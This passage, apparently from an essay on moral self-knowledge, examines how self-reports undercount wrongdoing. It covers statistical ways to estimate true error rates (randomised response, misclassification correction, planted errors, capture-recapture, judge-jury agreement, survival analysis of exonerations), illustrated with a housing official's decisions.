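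It is hard to show that people have this aim, because they could behave like their peers for other reasons. They face similar temptations, and a well-intentioned person may treat her colleagues' behaviour as evidence of what is permissible. A better test is how people respond when they learn that they have been doing more than others. Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how their energy use compared with their neighbours' (*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, 2007). Households that had been using less than average began to use more. This fits Schwitzgebel's view, although some households may have concluded that saving energy mattered less than they had thought.

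An official who claims extra hours because everyone does is well-intentioned only if she sincerely believes that the practice is permissible because everyone does it. It isn't enough for her to think that it is no worse than what her colleagues do.

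## What self-reports of wrongdoing leave out

An auditor might ask an official how often she claims hours she didn't work. To answer correctly, the official must have noticed which claims were wrong, remember them, add them up and be willing to tell the auditor. If she made 60 wrong claims, noticed 30, remembers 20 and admits to 10, the auditor will learn of one in six.

### Remembering a selfish choice

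Psychologists tested people's memory for their own selfishness in five experiments with 3,190 participants. Each participant decided how to split money with five anonymous partners in turn. A few minutes later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them what share they had given away on average, and paid a bonus for accurate answers. In all but the first experiment, participants had said in advance how much a person in their position could fairly keep.

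On average, people who had given at least as much as they thought fair remembered their choices accurately, while people who had given less remembered being more generous than they were. The effect was modest. In the third experiment, 143 of 604 people fell short of their own standard, and more than half of them recalled their average correctly. Of the 64 who didn't, about two thirds (roughly 43) overstated their generosity and the rest understated it.

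These people don't seem to have forgotten what they gave and guessed that it was whatever they considered fair, because people who had given more than they thought fair didn't remember giving less. The amount itself didn't seem to matter either, since people who gave little and thought that was fair showed no clear bias.

The bias disappeared when people felt no responsibility for what they gave. In the last two experiments, 709 people chose freely, and then about 580 others each had to enter the same choices as someone in the first group. The researchers told the second group that they were not responsible for the amounts. Those who accepted this remembered accurately, even when the amounts fell below their own standard. Those who felt responsible anyway and had fallen short remembered giving more than they had. The researchers did not assign people to feel responsible, so those who did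 may have differed from the rest in other ways. But people who had to copy the choices of someone who had freely fallen short showed no significant bias, so the choices themselves probably did not cause the bias.

Some participants may have remembered correctly but given up the bonus to look generous. The researchers doubt this, because the participants were anonymous and knew that the experimenters could check their answers.

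The finding applies less directly to well-intentioned agents. These participants had acted against a standard they had stated minutes earlier, while the housing official thought each refusal permissible when she signed it. The bias is therefore most likely to affect the few decisions that troubled her, which are also the ones she is most able to report. She also has to remember them for months rather than minutes, which could make the bias larger, although the researchers note that guilt may help people remember serious wrongs.

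### Turning memories into a rate

Someone who remembers events accurately can still misjudge how common they are. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, asked 581 people online how much of their conversation concerned morality. The average answer was between 18% and 25%, depending on the question's wording. The researchers also analysed 50,961 snippets of talk from 542 other people, who carried a recorder that switched on briefly at intervals during the day. Only 4.7% of the snippets had moral content, even though the coders counted remarks such as "I love you" as moral. In a separate sample of Facebook posts, the figure was 2.2%.

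The apparent exaggeration is at least fourfold, but the two figures measure different things. The main question was what share of conversations *touch on* morality, and a conversation can do that once and be about something else the rest of the time. Suppose each conversation is five snippets long, and each snippet has an independent 4.7% chance of moral content. Then 21% of conversations (1 − 0.953^5) would touch on morality, almost exactly what people said. Moral remarks probably come in clusters, which would lower this figure, but the difference in units could still explain much of the gap.

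Participants also said that about 18% of their conversations were *about* morality, which is harder to defend. They probably counted any conversation in which a topic came up, because their answers for the 15 topics add up to more than 150%, and even fashion, the least common, got 8%. Similarly, an official who says she is unfair "about 5% of the time" could be counting decisions, applicants or days.

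Self-reports can also raise the count of wrongs. Atari and colleagues suggest that prompting people several times a day to report moral events, as Hofmann's team did, may lead them to look for such events and find more.

Poor self-knowledge produces a more predictable error. Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior*, model a person who wants to answer accurately but has only a rough impression of herself. Her best answer is a compromise between that impression and what she believes about people in general:

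report = (average + *τ* × own impression) / (1 + *τ*)

Here *τ* measures how well she knows herself. If *τ* is zero, she reports the average, and the higher it is, the more she relies on her own impression.

Suppose *τ* is 1 for every official, and they all know that their office gets 8% of its decisions wrong. An official who gets 20% wrong will report 14% on average, and one who gets 2% wrong will report 5%. Nobody is lying, and the average of all the reports is correct, but the worst official looks much better than she is. If the officials wrongly believe that the office's rate is 2%, these two reports fall to 11% and 2%, and the average report falls from 8% to 5%.

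To test the model, the researchers paid people to estimate how many dots were in images. Estimates leaned towards the average number, especially when people saw each image for half a second instead of 7.5 seconds. The researchers also found a way to identify people who know themselves well. These people tend to give different answers to different questions but the same answer when a question is repeated. Among people who scored high on this measure, self-rated altruism explained 36% of the variation in altruistic behaviour, compared with 13% in the full sample. But the method assumes that people's impressions of themselves are right on average, so an official who was consistently wrong about her own fairness could also score well.

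### Checking reports against records

An advantage of lie diaries is that people record each lie soon after telling it, but researchers still have to trust the entries. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 573 professors, about a third of them ethicists, and checked some of their answers against membership lists and voting records. They had also sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students.

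| Conduct | What professors reported | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging to the American Philosophical Association (philosophers only) | 78% | 68% |
| Voting in the 2008 presidential election | 98% | 96% |
| Number of elections voted in since 2000 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Answering student emails, among professors who said they answered all of them | 100% | about 65% |

The professors were accurate about voting and even forgot some elections they had voted in, although Americans tend to overreport voting. They were much less accurate about email. About half said they answered every message from a student, but of the 122 who said this and certainly received all three test emails, only 31% answered all three. Across the whole survey, professors' answers about email explained just 2% of the variation in whether they replied. Some later said they had taken "student" to mean a student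 whose name they recognised, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

One likely reason for the difference is that voting is a distinct event on a known date, while a professor who forgets to answer an email usually has nothing to remind her of it later. The membership figures are harder to explain. About two in five of the philosophers who weren't on the list said they were members. Schwitzgebel and Rust think these philosophers wanted to look good, but some may not have noticed that their membership had lapsed.

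The researchers also checked answers without records by asking a general question and then asking about the most recent occasion. If people eat meat at one meal a week, at most one in seven (14%) should have eaten it at their last evening meal. Among professors who reported eating meat at one meal a week, 21% had. The housing office could ask officials how often they leave early on Fridays, and then whether they left early last Friday. If most say one Friday in ten but 30% left early last Friday, they are probably underestimating, unless that Friday was unusual.

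Near the end of the survey, the professors had to say whether they had answered any questions dishonestly, and between 2% and 4% of each group said yes. Yet 56% of the philosophers had given at least one answer that looked suspicious by these checks, and 15% had given two or more. Innocent mistakes could explain many of these answers. Philosophers with two or more suspicious answers condemned dishonesty in surveys slightly more strongly than the others did, so strict standards were not a sign of accuracy.

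Few kinds of conduct leave a record that self-reports can be checked against. In *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, Bollich (2016) had 216 students wear a small audio recorder for several days, and coders listened for acts such as expressing sympathy or gratitude. Each student, and up to five people who knew them, also reported how the student behaved. The students' reports agreed moderately with those of their peers, but neither matched the recordings well.

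Part of this mismatch probably comes from the recordings. A device that records 30 seconds every ten minutes captures only 5% of the day. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) report in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness* that even teams of three or four coders often agree only modestly about what they hear. This noise can hide real self-knowledge. If noise made up 20% of the variation in self-reports and 70% of the variation in recordings, a true correlation of 0.6 between what people say and what they do would appear as 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.29. The recordings are also better evidence about warmth than about wrongdoing, because a lie usually sounds the same as the truth.

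### Making it safe to admit

People may also know what they did and not admit it. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2022), in *Being good to look good*, analysed answers from 34,323 people in the European Social Survey. At least half said they had done none of seven listed wrongs, such as making a false insurance claim, in the past five years. Interviewers asked them face to face, and the researchers warn that some people may have underreported to protect their reputations. People also describe themselves more favourably when more depends on their answers. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a comparison in which job applicants rated themselves 0.86 standard deviations higher on fairness than people who filled in the same questionnaire for research.

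*Randomised response* is a method of hiding each person's answer while still estimating the rate for the group. Suppose 1,000 officials each roll a die in private before answering whether they have ever falsified a file. Those who roll a one must say yes, those who roll a six must say no, and the rest must tell the truth. If 250 say yes, about 167 of them did so because of the die. The other 83 are among the 667 or so who had to tell the truth, so the estimated rate is 83 out of 667, or 12.5%. As a formula:

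(0.25 − 1/6) / (4/6) = 0.125

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, compared with 2 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The office would have to ask about four times as many people to bring the margin down to 2 points.

The protection is also incomplete. In this example, an official who says yes has a 42% chance of having falsified a file, compared with 3% for one who says no. Someone who has done nothing wrong and rolls a one may therefore be reluctant to say yes. If a fifth of the officials who rolled a one said no instead, the estimate would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%.

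### Surveys of research misconduct

Scientists have used direct and randomised questions to find out how often their colleagues cheat. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices.

Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands for *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022). They used randomised response for the two most serious questions and estimated that, in the previous three years, 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it. They asked directly about 11 less serious practices, and 51.3% of respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one.

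We can't tell whether privacy doubled the number of confessions, because the Dutch survey did not also ask its respondents about fabrication directly. The surveys also differed in date, country and wording, and their margins of error overlap. Fanelli's average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.5%, and the Dutch figure for fabrication from 2.9% to 5.7%.

Self-reports also leave out the people who don't answer. At the Dutch institutions where the team could calculate a response rate, it was only 21%. If everyone else fabricated data twice as often as those who answered, the true rate would be 7.7%, and if they did so half as often, it would be 2.6%. Small surveys are even less informative. In *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, 187 British academics took part, but only about half of them completed the direct questions or either of two indirect methods.

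### Confessions from people who did nothing

Researchers have usually judged methods such as randomised response by whether more people confess, assuming that a higher figure is more truthful. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested this assumption on 6,152 people recruited online. Participants could cheat at dice to win $2, and then had to say whether they had played honestly. In one game, the researchers recorded every roll and knew who had cheated, while in the other they could only estimate how many people had. Answers were no more truthful with randomised response than with direct questions.

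They also tested a related method called the *crosswise model*. An official would see two statements, such as "I have falsified a file" and "I was born in November or December", and say only whether her answers to the two are the same or different. If a share *s* of people say "the same", and a share *p* were born in those months, the estimated rate of falsifying is

(*s* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

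Suppose that none of the officials has falsified anything and that one in six was born in those months. The other five sixths (83%) should say "the same", because their answer to both statements is no, and the estimated share of officials who have falsified something is then zero. But if 10% of the officials misunderstand the instructions and answer at random, the share who say "the same" falls to 80%, and the estimate rises to 5%.

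Höglinger and Jann found that fewer cheats denied cheating under the crosswise model, but that it also misclassified a substantial number of honest players as cheats. Anyone counting only confessions would have concluded that the method worked. *More than random responding* defends the method with evidence that its results don't just reflect random answers. Even so, researchers who get a high crosswise estimate need to check how many innocent people it counts as guilty.

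Admitting to cheating an unknown researcher out of $2 is also not very embarrassing. Randomised response may do better than direct questions when someone could lose her job by telling the truth, although people with that much to lose may also be less willing to trust that the die roll will protect them.

All these methods are designed to remove the fear of admitting wrongdoing, but they can't help people report what they never noticed. In the Dutch survey, only 0.8% of respondents said they frequently reviewed manuscripts, grant applications or colleagues unfairly. Nora, the chemist who rejected her rival's proposal, would not be among them. She believes she judged it fairly, so rolling a die first would not change her answer. If the auditor could guarantee complete privacy, the official with 60 wrong claims might admit to all 20 she remembers, but the auditor would not hear about the 10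 she has forgotten and the 30 she never noticed.

### Asking people who know them

Other people may notice what the official missed, and they have less reason to protect her self-image. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* found that people who knew each other well tended to assume the other's character was like their own, but their ratings of each other still agreed fairly well with self-ratings. Low ratings for honesty and proneness to guilt were also associated with more misconduct at work, whether the ratings came from the people themselves or from their acquaintances.

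A person and her friend can agree about her character and both be wrong, because friends learn much of what they know about someone from her. In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson therefore separate the view of a person's character that she shares with her informants from the views that only she or only they hold. The informants' separate view could reveal something missing from her self-report, but it could also reflect gossip or a grudge.

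More often, informants are too kind. Sun and Schwitzgebel report that informants tend to describe people even more favourably than people describe themselves, which some psychologists call a "pal-serving" bias. People tend to nominate informants who think well of them, and informants who think badly of someone may not want to report her wrongdoing. The ideal informant knows the person well but doesn't particularly like her, and is hard to find because those who know someone well usually like her.

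Asking more people reduces random error but not a bias they all share. Suppose five colleagues rate the official's fairness out of 100, and each rating is typically off by 10 points at random. Averaging the five reduces the random error to about 4.5 points. But if their liking for her also raises every rating by 8 points, the average will be raised by 8 points too.

Peers' reports may also be of limited use in helping people improve. CORDIS's *Increasing Self-Knowledge to Promote Moral Behavior*, a progress report on a European research project, describes pilot studies that gave people feedback on their moral character. Feedback from peers added little to feedback based on people's own answers. But the researchers were looking for feedback that would motivate people to change, so this doesn't show that peers' reports were less accurate.

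### Choosing between the measures

Sun and Schwitzgebel consider what it would take to measure how good a person is overall, and find serious problems with every available method. The table summarises their judgements, assuming that the informants know the person from different parts of her life.

| Requirement | Self-report | Several informants | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges have the relevant information | Probably met | Major difficulty | Doesn't apply |
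| They interpret it without bias | Major difficulty | Significant difficulty | Doesn't apply |
| They are willing to report it truthfully | Major difficulty | Major difficulty | Doesn't apply |
| The measure covers the person's conduct in general | Probably met | Probably met | Significant difficulty |
| It is practical on a large scale | Probably met | Significant difficulty | Major difficulty |

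The first row rates self-reports too highly as a way to find out how often someone acts wrongly. Sun and Schwitzgebel reason that people are always present for their own actions and know their own thoughts and circumstances. But the official was present for all 1,000 of her decisions and still missed most of her errors.

Sun and Schwitzgebel's main objection to observing behaviour is that a few acts reveal little about a whole person. Someone who never cheats at dice may be cruel to her children. This matters less for an error rate in a single job, because the official's files contain the decisions the office wants to know about, and the office doesn't need to infer any wider virtue from them. Sun and Schwitzgebel accept that narrower aims are easier to meet.

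Self-reports are more useful for learning why people acted as they did. For example, researchers often treat keeping money in an experiment as selfish, but Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which 47% of online workers said they had kept a bonus instead of donating it mainly because they needed the money. Some may have been making excuses, but researchers could not have learned from the payment records alone that financial need was a possible motive.

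Self-reports can also rank people in the wrong order. Sun and Schwitzgebel speculate that better people may sometimes rate themselves lower because they are more aware of their faults. Someone who understands how sexism works may see traces of it in herself that a more sexist colleague would not look for. Suppose one official makes 60 wrong decisions and recognises 9 of them, while another makes 30 and recognises 18. If both answer truthfully, the second will report twice as many errors despite making half as many.

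## Estimating an error rate when many errors go unnoticed

An official's list of the decisions she thinks she got wrong leaves out the errors she never noticed and may include some decisions that were right. If she knew how often she misses an error and how often she mistakes a right decision for a wrong one, she could work out her true error rate from the list.

Suppose an official thinks that 4% of her decisions were wrong. Call this *r*, her self-observed rate. Let *e* be her true error rate, *s* her detection rate and *f* her false-alarm rate for wrongness. The errors she recognises make up a share *es* of all her decisions, and the right decisions she thinks were wrong make up a share (1 − *e*)*f*, so

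*r* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Solving this for the true error rate gives

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If her false-alarm rate is 1%, the same 4% list can mean very different things:

| Share of her errors that she recognises | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 33% |

The formula works well for someone who has all the numbers, but the housing official knew only that she had listed 1.2% of her decisions. She didn't know her detection rate (15%) or her false-alarm rate (0.3%), which she would have needed to calculate the panel's error rate of about 6%.

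False alarms also affect the estimate, because right decisions usually far outnumber wrong ones. If an official recognises 30% of her errors and judges 4% of all her decisions to be wrong, her implied error rate is about 10% if she mistakenly condemns 1% of her right decisions, but only 3.7% if she is anxious and condemns 3% of them.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is sometimes wrong. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to HIV test results from 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive. In another study, which compared the same kind of test with a more reliable one, the test detected 94% of infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is that 2.4% of the women had HIV, so more than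 half of the positive results were probably false. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because 32 people are too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely.

As Edwards and colleagues point out, the observed rate rules out some combinations of detection and false-alarm rates. If the official does better than chance at recognising her errors, her observed 4% must lie between her false-alarm rate and her detection rate. This doesn't help much, because her true error rate could still be anything from zero, if her false-alarm rate is 4%, to 100%, if her detection rate is 4%.

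People often skip the correction and treat the known errors as the total. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, once put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) explain in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that this figure came from dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. It is correct only if the courts have discovered every false conviction, but about 95% of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and courts review few of those. According to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (2026), a national registry listed 3,797 exonerations since 1989. Estimating an error rate from this count of detected errors requires knowing what share of false convictions are discovered.

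### Why introspection cannot supply the detection rate

The official's detection rate is the number of errors she recognised divided by the number she made. She knows the first number roughly, but the second includes the errors she didn't recognise. If she knew how many of those there were, she wouldn't need the formula to find her error rate.

When an agent looks back on her decisions, a wrong one that she hasn't recognised seems just like a right one. She may feel sure that she would have noticed if she had made many more mistakes, but she would feel equally sure whether she had missed five errors or five hundred.

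According to The Psychologist, Caputo and Dunning (2005) argued that people can never really know how well they have done, because they can't easily know which solutions they failed to think of. The two researchers conceded that their own study must have had faults they couldn't identify.

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue that people need the same knowledge to recognise a correct judgement as to make one. If so, people who make many errors will often notice few of them. An official who misunderstands the reasonable-efforts test will still misunderstand it when she rereads her files. This applies less to slips, since someone who types a 2 instead of a 7 knows which number she meant.

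False alarms are much easier to check for than missed errors. A colleague could review the 12 files on the official's list and tell her that three of those decisions were right. Someone would have to go through the other 988 files, which she sees no reason to reopen, to find the 51 errors she missed.

### How missed errors distort the mix of causes

The official may also want to know how many of her errors were honest. Suppose she makes 100 wrong decisions, 60 by honest error and 40 by rationalising. Suppose also that she recognises half of the honest errors but only a tenth of the rationalised ones, since people have more trouble seeing motives that fall short of their own standards.

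| | Honest | Motivated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors she made | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors she recognises | 30 | 4 | 34 |

Of the 34 errors she sees, 30 (88%) were honest, but the true share is 60%. If she knew that she catches only 34% of her errors overall, she would correct the total to 100 but still conclude that about 88 were honest. To correct the share, she would need a separate detection rate for each kind of error.

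Becoming better at finding errors could make this worse. Suppose she takes a course on payslips and forms, and the next year she recognises 80% of her honest errors but still only 10% of the motivated ones. If she makes the same errors as before, she will notice 52 of them, and 92% of those will be honest. Her estimate of how often she is wrong will improve, but she will have a less accurate idea of why. She may then ask for more training, even though a shorter approval form would do more to stop her rationalising on Fridays.

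### Having someone else review the decisions

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to have someone else review a random sample of the decisions that the official thinks were right. In a sample of 100 of the 988 files the official didn't list, a perfect reviewer would find about five errors. This suggests about 50 errors among all 988, and adding the nine she recognised gives nearly 60. The estimate is rough, because five errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a total of anywhere from about 25 to 120.

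Hospitals' incident reports are similar to the official's list. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) investigated harm to 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded it. The results are in *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the survey covered 266 events at 154 hospitals. The hospitals had failed to record 49% of them, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, so their detection rate was between 35% and 51%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not record the event because they did not consider it harm.

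In 2012 HHS OIG found that hospitals missed 86% of such events. If hospitals had harmed the same number of patients in both periods, the number in their own records would still have at least doubled. An official who starts keeping careful notes could similarly conclude that she is making more errors when she is only noticing more of them.

An official working alone could draw a random sample of her own files, but she would have no reviewer who can recognise the errors she can't. If she reviews the sample herself, she will mostly confirm what she already thinks.

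### Planting errors

This kind of review takes a lot of work because someone has to establish the right answer in every case. Planting errors is easier, since whoever plants them already knows they are wrong. The share of planted errors that people catch directly measures their detection rate.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into scientific papers and gave them to 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. They trained some of the reviewers to find such errors. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. They found an average of 3.0 (33%) in the third, so training made little difference. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, and may have read them more or less carefully than usual.

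Airports routinely plant fake threats for their security officers to find. Their X-ray systems project a picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and record whether the officer notices it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. Each officer had to see about 100 before the scores gave even a rough idea of who was better at the job, and more than 200 on average before the scores were reliable enough to justify consequences such as extra training.

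The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Officers who caught more of the fictional threats also caught more of the real items, which suggests that the fictional threats measure a real skill. But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional threats, some of which look artificial. An airport that relied on the fictional threats alone would therefore overestimate how many real items its officers catch.

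Planting errors can also change the detection rate. People are more likely to notice things that come up often. At this airport, about 3% of bags contained a fictional threat, while real bombs are extremely rare, so officers were probably more alert than they would have been without the fictional threats.

A manager in the housing office could plant 100 wrong decisions in the files that the official rereads in December. If she catches 15 of them, her detection rate is about 15%, and the nine real errors she caught imply about 60 in all. Because chance affects how many planted errors she catches, the true total could easily be anywhere from 40 to 100.

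The manager can alter a figure on a payslip, but he can't plant a decision that the official talked herself into. Suppose she is the official who recognised 34 errors out of 100, and she catches half of the planted payslip errors. The manager would estimate that she made 68 errors, because he would wrongly assume that she catches her rationalisations as often as she catches misread payslips.

She can't plant errors for herself, because she would know where they were. A computer could change figures at random without revealing which ones, but only someone who understands the rules better than she does could devise subtler errors.

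### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they both missed, even if nobody knows the right answers in advance. Suppose they read the same files separately. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The second reviewer therefore caught 12 of the 30 errors the first one found, or 40%. If the second reviewer's 20 errors are also 40% of all the errors, the total is 50. Together the reviewers found 38, so about 12 remain.

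The mathematician George Polya gave the general argument for misprints in a book. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, supposes that there are *M* misprints, and that two proofreaders have chances *p* and *q* of noticing any given one. They should then find about *Mp* and *Mq* misprints, and about *Mpq* should be on both lists. If the lists contain *A* and *B* misprints, with *C* in common, then

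*M* ≈ *AB* / *C*

which here is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The chances *p* and *q* cancel out, so nobody needs to know either reader's detection rate beforehand. Ecologists count animals in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, has since worked out a more realistic mathematical model of the proofreading problem.

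With lists this short, the estimate of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 either way. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two readers notice misprints independently, an assumption Polya calls essential. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* warns that if some errors are harder to find than others, the formula underestimates how many remain.

Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and two readers each have an 80% chance of finding any easy error and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each reader will find about 45 errors, and about 32.5 will be on both lists. The formula then gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 errors in total. The readers will think they have missed about five errors between them, when they have missed more than 40.

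The formula can also overestimate the total if the readers are good at finding different kinds of errors. Suppose one reader finds 80% of 50 arithmetical errors and 10% of 50 misapplied rules, and the other does the reverse. Each again finds 45 errors, but only about eight are found by both, so the formula gives about 250 errors when there are 100. I expect underestimates to be more common when both readers have had the same training, because both will find the same errors hard to see.

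An official working alone might try to be both reviewers by reading her files in December and again in January. Suppose the files contain 60 errors, and she lists nine each time, eight of which are the same. The formula gives a total of about ten. For a better estimate, she needs a second reader who tends to miss different errors than she does.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Reviewers can estimate an error rate without searching for errors. If two people decide the same cases separately, how often they agree is evidence of how often they are right. The statistician Bruce Spencer used this idea in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006) to estimate how accurate American juries are. His data came from 290 criminal trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and the county that includes Phoenix. The judge in each trial told researchers what verdict he or she would have given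 without a jury. Judge and jury agreed 77% of the time.

In *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2007), Spencer first derives a minimum error rate from almost no assumptions. Whenever judge and jury disagree, one of them is wrong. They disagreed in 23% of trials, so the less accurate one must have been wrong in at least half of those, or 11.5% of all trials.

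This limit ignores trials in which both were wrong. To allow for them, suppose judge and jury are equally accurate, each with a probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has a probability of *p*², and when both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)². So

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77

which has the solution

*p* = (1 + √(2 × 0.77 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.87

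Juries therefore reached the correct verdict in an estimated 87% of these trials. The equation has a second solution, 13%, because two people who are usually wrong will agree as often as two people who are usually right. We have to rule this out by assuming that juries are right more than half the time.

The 87% estimate is probably too high, because judges and juries hear the same evidence. If a confident eyewitness picks out the wrong man, both are likely to believe her and reach the same wrong verdict, but the formula counts most agreements as correct verdicts. Every row of the table below fits the 77% agreement rate.

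| Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Accuracy of the jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2% | 23% | 87% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% | 82% |
| 66% | 11% | 23% | 78% |

The first row assumes that errors are independent. In the second, judge and jury agree about 6.5 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and in the third, about 11.5 points more often. We can't determine from the agreement rate which row is correct.

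Spencer also assumes that judges are at least as accurate as juries. If judges are 10 points more accurate, the estimate for juries falls to 82% even if errors are independent. The estimate could instead be too low if juries sense which verdict the judge wants and react against it, but he thinks this is unusual. He warns against applying the results to other trials because the 290 trials studied were not a representative sample.

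The researchers had also asked judges and jurors how strong the evidence was, which allowed Spencer to fit a more detailed model. The model's estimate of the juries' accuracy was 83%, with an estimated 25% of innocent defendants convicted and 14% of guilty ones acquitted. These estimates are sensitive to a few trials. When Spencer left out five in which juries had convicted despite rating the evidence as weak, the estimated share of innocent defendants convicted fell to 17%.

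Models like this tend to overstate people's accuracy even when there are three answers to compare. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (2008), also by Spencer, discusses a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways. The model estimated from their answers that only 2% of those who had received a D or an F denied it when asked directly. University records showed that 26% had. Graduates who forget or hide a bad grade in one answer will probably do the same in the next, so their answers agree even though they are wrong.

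The official would face the same problem if she decided each case three times and counted how often she agreed with herself. She needs to compare her decisions with those of other people whose errors have different causes from hers. Even that would not reveal a wrong that their whole society fails to recognise.

### Waiting for errors to come to light

Some errors come to light only years later, and only if someone keeps looking. Of the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117, or 1.6%, were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. Gross and colleagues estimate that at least 4.1% were innocent.

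The 1.6% is too low partly because many of the sentences were recent. Exonerations took ten years on average, and some of these prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two. It is also too low because courts had changed the sentences of 36% of the prisoners, usually to life in prison, and prisoners no longer facing execution were only about one eighth as likely to be exonerated. Lawyers and judges pay far more attention to a possible mistake when the prisoner may be executed.

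The researchers therefore tried to estimate how many prisoners would have been exonerated if all of them had stayed under threat of execution. They used *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to estimate how many patients will die of a disease when some leave the study early. They counted exonerations instead of deaths, and treated prisoners who left death row for any other reason like patients who left the study.

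The method counts exonerations only among those still under threat at the time. If *n* prisoners are under threat at the start of a period and *d* of them are exonerated during it, the chance of getting through that period without exoneration is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these chances together for all the periods and subtracting the result from 1 gives the overall chance of exoneration:

1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

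Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death and exonerate 20 of them in the first ten years. Another 480 then have their sentences reduced. Of the 500 who remain under threat of execution, courts exonerate 10 over the next ten years. In total, 3% of the original 1,000 were exonerated. But 2% of those under threat were exonerated each decade, so the estimated share exonerated if everyone stayed under threat for 20 years is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%.

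In the real data, this method gave an estimate of 4.1% for prisoners who remained under threat for 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). If that estimate is right, courts had detected only about two in five of the false convictions by the end of 2004.

The method assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this. Courts take special care not to execute innocent people, so the 943 prisoners who were executed were probably less likely to be innocent than those who stayed. But judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt may reduce his sentence, so the 2,675 whose sentences were reduced were probably more likely to be innocent.

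To see how much this matters, the researchers assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that those with reduced sentences would have been exonerated at twice the average rate. This gave an estimate of 4.4%. The doubled rate was a judgement, and using the average rate instead would give about 3.3%. So "at least 4.1%" depends on courts having been fairly good at moving innocent people off death row, which seems plausible but is hard to prove.

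Exoneration also doesn't prove innocence. If 10% of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But the researchers also count as guilty all 216 prisoners who spent more than 21.4 years on death row without being exonerated, and some of them may well have been innocent. Gross and his co-authors think more innocent prisoners are counted as guilty than the reverse, which is another reason they consider 4.1% a low estimate. They don't extend the estimate to other crimes, because the police and courts handle death-penalty cases differently.

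Nobody will spend decades trying to prove the official wrong. The nearest equivalent is the appeal board. Her office could use survival analysis to adjust for refusals too recent for applicants to have appealed, and for applicants who left the city before they could appeal. But families she wrongly refused may be especially likely to leave, because they had nowhere to stay. The method also requires appeals to eventually uncover nearly every wrong refusal, and few of the people she refuses ever appeal. Appeals would also miss all her wrong approvals, since nobody appeals against being given a room.

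## Whether to trust one's own judgement that a wrong is justified

The housing official has to make decisions even if she never learns her error rate. Suppose it is late on a Friday, and her office requires her to phone an applicant's relatives before refusing him on the grounds that he could stay with them. His sister isn't answering, and waiting for her to call back would delay two other families' decisions until Monday. Skipping the call seems best for everyone, and it would also let the official go home on time.

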